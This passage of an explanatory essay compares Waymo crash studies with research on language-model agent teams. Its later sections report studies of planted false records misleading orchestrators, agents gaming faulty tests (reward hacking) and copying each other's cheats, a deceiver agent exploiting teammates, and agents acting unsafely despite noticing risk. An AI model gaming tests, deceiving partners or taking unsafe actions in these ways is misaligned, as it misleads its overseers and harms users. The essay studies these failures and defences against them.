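Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all of whom worked at Waymo, tested both roles in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021). An outside engineering firm, which didn't know what the work was for, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. The researchers then replaced the drivers one at a time with a simulation of Waymo's software.

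A car that keeps to the speed limit might arrive late and miss the crash by luck. To prevent this, the researchers timed each responder run so that the Waymo would reach the point of collision if it ignored the other party. The other party never braked or swerved, even if the real one had.

The software took the initiator's place in 52 runs, and none of them ended in a crash. This result was almost certain, because a car that stops at red lights won't repeat a crash that began with someone running one. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a set of human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

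The other 39 runs, with the software in the responder's place, are more informative.

| What the crash involved | Runs | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle at an intersection | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| A pedestrian in the road | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A cyclist | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| An oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A vehicle striking from behind | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
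| Total | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The car was waiting at a red light in one, just setting off in another, and driving at a steady speed in the third.

In the four less severe crashes, someone turned left across the Waymo's path at the last moment. In one, the software cut the impact speed from 63 to 21 km/h and the estimated risk of a serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, where a motorcyclist made the turn, it cut the speed only from 69 to 56 km/h and the risk from 48% to 37%. The car would be blameless under RSS in both cases, but braking removed a much larger share of the risk in the first.

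The simulations probably overstate slightly how well the car would prevent crashes. Scanlon and colleagues had one reconstruction of each crash, based mostly on police documents, which seldom recorded surrounding traffic that might have blocked the car's view. The simulated sensors performed at their average level. The car avoided some intersection crashes by small margins, so slightly different positions or speeds could have changed the result in either direction.

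### Staying out of conflicts and escaping them

A careful car can prevent a crash by staying out of an emergency, which Scanlon and colleagues call *conflict avoidance*, or by getting out of one, which they call *collision avoidance*. They counted a maneuver as collision avoidance if the car braked harder than half the acceleration of gravity or steered about as sharply as drivers do to avoid a crash.

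Excluding the three strikes from behind, there were 36 responder runs. In 20 of them, the Waymo never needed an urgent manoeuvre because it had taken ordinary action early enough, such as slowing gently when a pedestrian began to cross. In the other 16 it did need one, and it avoided a crash in 12 and crashed less severely in four.

How many of those 16 could a good human driver have escaped? *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes NIEON, a model driver that Waymo uses for such comparisons. The name stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Its reaction times and evasive manoeuvres come from data on human drivers, but unlike any real driver, it is never drunk and never looks away. The researchers try braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and give the model whichever works best, while a person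 would have to guess.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, published by the engineering association SAE, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested this model on the 16 conflicts.

| | Waymo | Attentive-human model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

In all 16 cases, the Waymo reduced the risk of serious injury more than the model did. Still, the model did very well, and the Waymo prevented only two more crashes than the model by escaping conflicts better, while staying out of conflicts had prevented 20. This suggests that a careful car's advantage over the people in those fatal crashes came mostly from paying attention and slowing down early, and much less from superhuman reflexes.

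The study can't show that Waymo's advantage over an attentive person also accounts for the 20. As Scanlon and colleagues explain, the model driver starts each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's driving had produced. A real attentive driver might have arrived faster and had less room, or might have avoided some of the 16 conflicts.

The two kinds of avoidance also require different design choices. Better brakes and faster computers help with escapes. Staying out of conflicts depends more on speed, following distance and noticing early that someone may not give way, and it slightly lengthens trips on which nothing would have gone wrong.

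### Seventy-eight serious crashes

The Understanding AI article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* is based on Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. Each crash injured someone or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
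| Someone ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nobody touched the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 crashes where a Waymo was hit from behind, it was waiting at a stop sign or a traffic light. Because it was at rest, it met the standard of passive safety, but the crashes were still serious. One motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, landed in the path of another car, and died.

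The 12 crashes into a moving Waymo include three in which another car turned left in front of it and four in which an oncoming vehicle crossed into its lane. These kinds of conflict leave the least time and room to avoid a crash, as the simulations and the head-on figures would suggest.

The accounts come from Waymo, and wording can influence a reader. Jang had a language model decide from operators' accounts which vehicle had struck the other, and told it to go only by the points of contact. Those points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only 7 of them. A human reporter may read more sceptically, but the wording can still influence them.

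Understanding AI found only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit another road user and might plausibly share the blame. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off time. The car had braked from 27 km/h to 10 km/h, which Waymo says is more than a human driver could have managed. Even so, a more careful car might have been going slower outside a school at that hour.

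The other possible mistakes mostly involved excessive caution. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. In 2023, a car from another company, Cruise, moved after a crash and dragged a woman about six metres while pulling over. Neither a rule of always staying stopped nor one of always clearing the road would have been right in both cases.

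### Does hard braking invite a crash from behind?

RSS makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance, but many drivers don't. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 10 metres apart, and the driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks to about 7 metres and the cars don't collide. If it brakes at 7 m/s², the driver behind hits it at about 25 km/h. A car that detects a hazard early and slows gently therefore protects itself from collisions both in front and behind. Braking hard for a hazard that isn't there risks a rear-end collision.

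Early automated test cars seem to have been rear-ended more often than ordinary cars. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, studied cars tested in California between 2014 and 2020. Other vehicles rear-ended them 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for ordinary cars whose trips researchers had recorded. The ordinary rate rose to 7.6 in business and industrial districts, so part of the difference came from where companies tested. The test cars were hit more often while stopped than while moving. Goodall concludes that where and when the cars stopped was a likelier cause than how hard they braked.

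Ren, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes*, could compare automated and human driving more directly, because people sometimes drove the test cars in San Francisco. Rear-end crashes made up 57 of the 96 crashes in automated mode and 34 of the 84 in manual mode. But the samples are small, and a larger share of rear-end crashes could also mean that the automated cars had fewer crashes of other kinds.

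Waymo's cars already rarely hit the vehicle ahead. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports one such collision in 6.1 million miles of testing with trained operators, and it occurred only in a simulation of what the car would have done after another driver cut in and immediately braked.

Jang found no sign that abrupt braking was causing more recent driverless cars to be struck from behind. At junctions and in sideswipes, driverless cars were stationary at impact far more often than human-driven ones, but in rear-end crashes they were stationary less often (52% against 65%). This is weak evidence against a braking problem, because a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the car behind hits it. The lower rate of strikes from behind that Teoh and colleagues found is better evidence, though it could be due to chance.

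In 13 of the 78 serious crashes, another vehicle rear-ended a moving Waymo. In a separate case, a Waymo was rear-ended after it braked and changed lanes for a dog. Understanding AI also identifies a couple of crashes that may have followed *phantom braking*, where a car stops for something that isn't there. One Waymo had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. Hard braking probably causes some crashes, but it is mentioned in the accounts of only a small part of the 48.

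Stopping in the wrong place may be the more serious problem. On a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it over the next two minutes. Then an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain.

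That crash is not included in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which covers only crashes on surface streets in which something touches the Waymo. Police data also leave out vehicles that made no contact, so there is no human rate for comparison.

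## Does an agent stay safe when it relies on less careful agents?

Other road users can block or hit a driverless car, but they can't rewrite its sensor readings or make its software more reckless. Language-model agents often work in teams, where each one reads the others' reports and builds on their work. Careless teammates can pass a careful agent bad information, so that it acts carefully on a false belief. The agent can also pick up their bad habits and stop being careful.

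The accident model leaves out bad habits because it treats x, the agent's own care, as something the designer sets. If x falls when the agent sees careless work, testing the agent alone will overstate how careful it is in a team. Such a test could miss that an agent lacks unilateral caution because it is careful only when alone.

### A strong model and a weaker reader

Language-model agents often split up a task. An *orchestrator* hands out parts of it to *sub-agents*, which do the work and report back. The sub-agents are often weaker models, because these can cost a tenth as much to run.

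Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this arrangement in two widely used coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They made up 180 short facts and asked a question with two possible answers about each. The system had to find the answer in a set of files that contained the true record and a false one, which Wang and Mannby had planted to support the wrong answer. A careful reader could find signs that the planted record was false. The table shows how many of the 180 questions the system got wrong because of the false record.

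| Product and kind of false record | Strong model reads the files | Weaker model reads the files | Strong model relies on weaker sub-agent | Strong model relies on equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, kind A | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, kind B | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, kind B | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation alone doesn't cause these failures, since the strong models almost never failed when their sub-agents were equally strong. Wang and Mannby also had the orchestrators delegate with no false record present, and neither product made an error in 180 questions.

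Differences in the instructions may also have affected the results. A model that read the files itself had to choose between two named answers, while a sub-agent followed whatever instructions the orchestrator wrote. Wang and Mannby could match the instructions only in their own simple test system. But the equally strong sub-agents also followed the orchestrator's instructions, so the wording can't fully explain the results.

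The paper's title overstates the result a little. With kind A, the team failed on 75 questions and the weaker model alone failed on 136, so the orchestrator helped somewhat. But the weaker model had answered 18 of those 75 correctly on its own. Some of these 18 failures are due to chance, because repeated runs on the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

### When delegation made little difference

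Relying on a weaker model to read the evidence adds little risk when the strong model would fail too, because reading the original evidence protects an agent only if it contains signs that it is false. With another kind of false record, Codex's strong model failed on 172 of 180 questions by itself and on all 180 when it delegated the reading. Wang and Mannby also removed the signs of falsity from one kind of record. Claude Code then failed 175 times when the strong model read the files and 173 times when it delegated.

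In other settings, the false records had little or no effect, with or without a sub-agent. Codex completely ignored one kind, although the same kind misled weaker sub-agents in the researchers' own test system. The products also resisted records that contained open instructions to automated readers. In a code repository, where a single search could check a claim, the effect of delegation did not appear.

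The results from the code repository fit the explanation Wang and Mannby favour, that delegation removes the occasion to check. With kind A, the orchestrator in Claude Code took an average of 6.3 steps when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby call this explanation a hypothesis, because delegating also changes what the orchestrator sees. They haven't tested it, which would require keeping the delegation and either forcing or forbidding one look at the original record.

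The study's set-up also made checking harder than usual. To make Claude Code delegate, the study removed the orchestrator's tools for opening files, so the orchestrator could check a report only by asking a sub-agent again. In ordinary use it could open the file itself, though the study doesn't measure how often it would.

The strong model identified a sign of falsity all 180 times it opened a kind A record, but the weaker model's reports included that sign only 96 times. The orchestrator accepted the false record 64% of the time when the report left out the sign and 22% of the time when the report included it. Even a report that included the sign was therefore much less protective than the file. For kind B records, including the sign made no clear difference.

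Whether a model accepts a false claim also depends on how the claim arrives. In one comparison, models accepted a false report 85% of the time when it came back as a sub-agent's result, and 46% of the time when the same text came as a message from another agent. A designer who tests whether an orchestrator resists false messages from other agents may therefore learn little about how it treats results from its own sub-agents.

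### Cheating that spreads

An agent that spots every false record could still copy bad conduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each session of a model as one agent. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their designs and predictions in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish the task. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported it. The alternative was to game the test instead of doing the task, which the researchers call *reward hacking*.

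Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

Designers' instructions can make an agent less careful before any teammate does. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of agents in the teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone and received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that had an empty record and didn't receive it.

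When a cheat is accepted, other agents seem to learn both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when only the label changed, to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that approval matters. But many agents also copied cheats that nobody had approved, which suggests that they picked up the method. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. Leaving rejected work where other agents can read it is a risk, although Vaid didn't test whether deleting it would help.

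Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, and none of the code was marked as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so not all of the cheating came from the planted agent.

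The habit doesn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. But in a separate experiment, 70% of agents cheated again when they started a new problem in the same conversation where they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so dropping the conversation history removed most of the effect.

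One honest agent can slow the spread of cheating. In a small team where nothing was marked as accepted, a warning in the team's chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. The timing of the warning matters, because once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In the accident model, a warning that works is a favourable induced effect.

### Which models copy

One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. At least for this kind of task, this is how an agent would act if it stayed careful when others weren't.

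Results for other models limit how far that finding can be generalized. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models until they cheated by tampering with the test software, then showed their code to stronger models. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied the cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw. GPT-5.5 copied it less than 1% of the time on its first attempt. When that attempt failed and GPT-5.5 could try again with ten examples to draw on, it cheated in about a quarter of cases, which a test limited to first attempts would have missed.

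Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating grows as agents learn from each other's code. Suppose a small share x of the accepted programs are cheats, and each agent reads k accepted programs before writing its own.

1. The chance that an agent reads a cheat is about kx.
2. If it reads one, it copies the cheat with probability θ.
3. If it reads none, it writes an honest program that passes with probability u.
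4. Among the programs that pass in the next round, the share of cheats is therefore about kxθ/u.

The share is multiplied each round by

R = kθ/u

so cheating grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. (An epidemic grows or fades by the same rule.) If agents read five programs, copy a cheat 10% of the time and solve 80% of problems honestly, R is about 0.6. On harder problems, where they solve only 30%, R is about 1.7. The agents are no more willing to cheat in the second case, but there is less honest work to dilute the cheats.

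A more careful agent has a lower θ, which protects its own work and slows the spread to others. But the formula assumes that θ stays constant, and in some chains it didn't. As Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed a cheat along on hard problems, comments justifying the cheat accumulated in the code and became more persuasive at each step.

Orchestrators that didn't copy the cheating could still reward it. When choosing an agent for a task, several picked the cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same model, because the cheating agent's record of passing tests looked better.

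### Teams with one faulty member

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put a single faulty agent into teams organized in three different ways, using models that are now several generations old. Performance fell by 23.7% when agents passed work down a line, 10.5% when they talked as equals, and 5.5% when they worked in a hierarchy.

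*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It tested healthy agents whose messages to each other were lost, delayed or damaged. The hierarchy and the line each completed about 3% of tasks, while the team of equals completed 53%.

The two studies used the word "hierarchy" for different things. Huang and colleagues tested hierarchies in which the top agent saw several answers to the same question, so it could spot a bad one. Zhou and colleagues tested a hierarchy in which the agent making the final check had no other source if the evidence failed to arrive. Nearly all of the advantage held by the team of equals came from cases where the final message delivering the evidence was faulty, because its members could get the evidence another way. When the same fault affected every route, attempts to recover the evidence failed.

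A second route helped more than a better model. Switching to the team of equals rescued 19% to 27% of failed tasks, while switching to a different language model rescued less than 5%. When only part of a message arrived, 76% of the failures that followed gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong.

A commander can be a single point of failure in the same way. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), language-model agents defended an area against intruders. When a commander assigned the tasks, lost messages, false reports and limited radio range raised the share of games with a successful intrusion by 10 to 18 percentage points, compared with at most 5 points when the defenders agreed on assignments among themselves.

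These agents have difficulty reaching agreement. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found that groups often failed to agree on a number even when every member was honest and none cared which number they chose. The theorem about Byzantine generals gives the number of traitors that a well-designed procedure can withstand, but agents that just talk to each other may not follow such a procedure. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups failed to agree well within that limit. They agreed again when each agent applied a standard filter that discards extreme values to the numbers it received. An agent can filter its own inputs this way, but the group agrees only if enough of the others do the same.

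Teams can also limit a saboteur's influence by giving everyone's opinion a similar weight. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of four lost very little when one member tried to sabotage them, because the members tended to compromise. But they also compromised with experts, and on difficult test questions teams scored 6% to 41% below their best member. Telling them who the expert was didn't close the gap.

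An agent can rely on others more safely by learning which ones to trust. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes a team that gradually reduced the influence of members that behaved badly, and coped even when most of the team was adversarial. This experimental result doesn't guarantee safety, and an adversary might behave well until it had earned trust.

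### Teams with one greedy member

Greed is harder to contain than error when agents share a resource. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had four copies of a small model share an orchard. In each round, an agent could pick apples or clean up waste, and the orchard yielded less if too few agents cleaned. They told one agent to deceive the others for its own benefit and told the other three not to take advantage of anyone.

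When the agents could send messages, the deceiver earned 7.13 apples a round, up from 3.76 without messages, while each cooperator earned 1.38, down from 2.14. The total harvest rose slightly. The deceiver often promised to clean and then picked apples while the others went on cleaning.

The same kind of deceiver did badly in a two-player game because its partner could stop cooperating. In the orchard, though, the cooperators couldn't clean for each other without also cleaning for the deceiver. Similarly, a driverless car that gives way to everyone also gives way to drivers who take advantage of it.

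Other groups have restrained a selfish member. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents each received 20 tokens per round. The tokens they put into a common pot grew by 60%, and the five shared the total equally. An agent got back only 0.32 of each token it put in, so a selfish agent would contribute nothing. One model, Qwen, contributed nothing when it played with copies of itself, but when it played with four Claude agents, members of the group contributed something 99.5% of the time.

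In experiments by Seyedin and colleagues, two selfish models were too many for a group of five to sustain cooperation without a manager, and both drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round. With an elected manager who could fine and reward members, models in mixed groups contributed something in 99% to 100% of decisions. This evidence is weak because contributing a single token counted as cooperation and each set-up was run only five times.

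Punishment doesn't always work either, so a designer can't assume that a fine will discourage greed. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), contributions fell slightly when agents could fine one another. With some models, the agents that gave more also received more punishment. The models were much smaller than those Seyedin and colleagues used, and the agents had no manager, so the two results may not conflict.

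### Checking for oneself

An agent depends less on its partners' care if it checks their reports before acting on them. Wang and Mannby tried three such checks in Claude Code, using sets of 40 questions.

| What the orchestrator or its sub-agent did | False record accepted |
|---|---|
| No extra check | 15 of 40 |
| Sub-agent had to quote the original record | 3 of 40 |
| Sub-agent learned that the files might be unreliable | 1 of 40 |
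| Orchestrator read the record itself | 0 of 40 |

The three checks performed too similarly to rank. Plain suspicion did surprisingly well, but it can work only if there is something suspicious to find.

Access to the original evidence mattered even more when an agent otherwise had only another agent's report. Wang and Mannby gave five strong models a report from another agent that had usually accepted a false claim. When it had, the models repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. When they had the original source, they made no errors in 780 cases. The first result is unsurprising because the models had no other information, but it shows that good judgement can't replace missing evidence.

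An orchestrator can have the sub-agent search and report exactly where it found the answer, then open only that file. This takes less work than reading everything, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. The orchestrator can then catch a false record that shows signs of being false, but it will miss a true record that the sub-agent overlooked. When a mistake would be serious, the orchestrator should do some of the searching too.

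A second opinion helps only if it is independent. If a sub-agent's reports are wrong 10% of the time and a checker catches four in five of those errors, the error rate falls to 2%. But if the checker is another copy of the sub-agent and accepts the same false records, the rate could stay at 10%. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, similarly notes that agents in a debate can persuade each other and become more confident without gaining any evidence.

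Checkers also need to judge work without seeing earlier verdicts. Hu and colleagues had separate agents review code before its release, and the reviewers blocked most cheats. But most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the original test. The strictest reviewers also rejected some honest work, so an agent that relies on checks has to accept some delay and waste.

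### Limiting what a bad report can do

Noticing a danger doesn't always stop an agent from acting. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary tasks along with one of 263 risky *skills*, which are packages of instructions and code that other people have published. Even the safest combination of model and software took an unsafe action in about 17% of tasks. Some agents recognised the risk and warned the user, but still took the unsafe action.

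An agent's permissions don't depend on its judgement in the moment. As Reid and colleagues explain, the language model only plans, and surrounding software called the *harness* turns its output into actions. The harness can block an action or require a person's approval first. If the harness has no way to make payments, then even in the worst case, no false report can lead the agent to make one.

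The limits have to cover every route to the harm. A cap of £100 on each payment still allows a loss of £100,000 if the agent can make a thousand payments. As in the hospital records example, an agent that can't send email may be able to pass a secret to one that can. Liu and colleagues add that such controls fail when nobody monitors one of the routes.

Tighter permissions also make an agent less useful, just as assuming the worst of every driver makes a car slower. An agent that books travel must be able to spend money, and one that repairs software must be able to change it. Even when an agent has only the permissions its job requires, its safety still depends on what it reads and whom it believes. An agent that can only give advice can also do harm if a person acts on a wrong answer.
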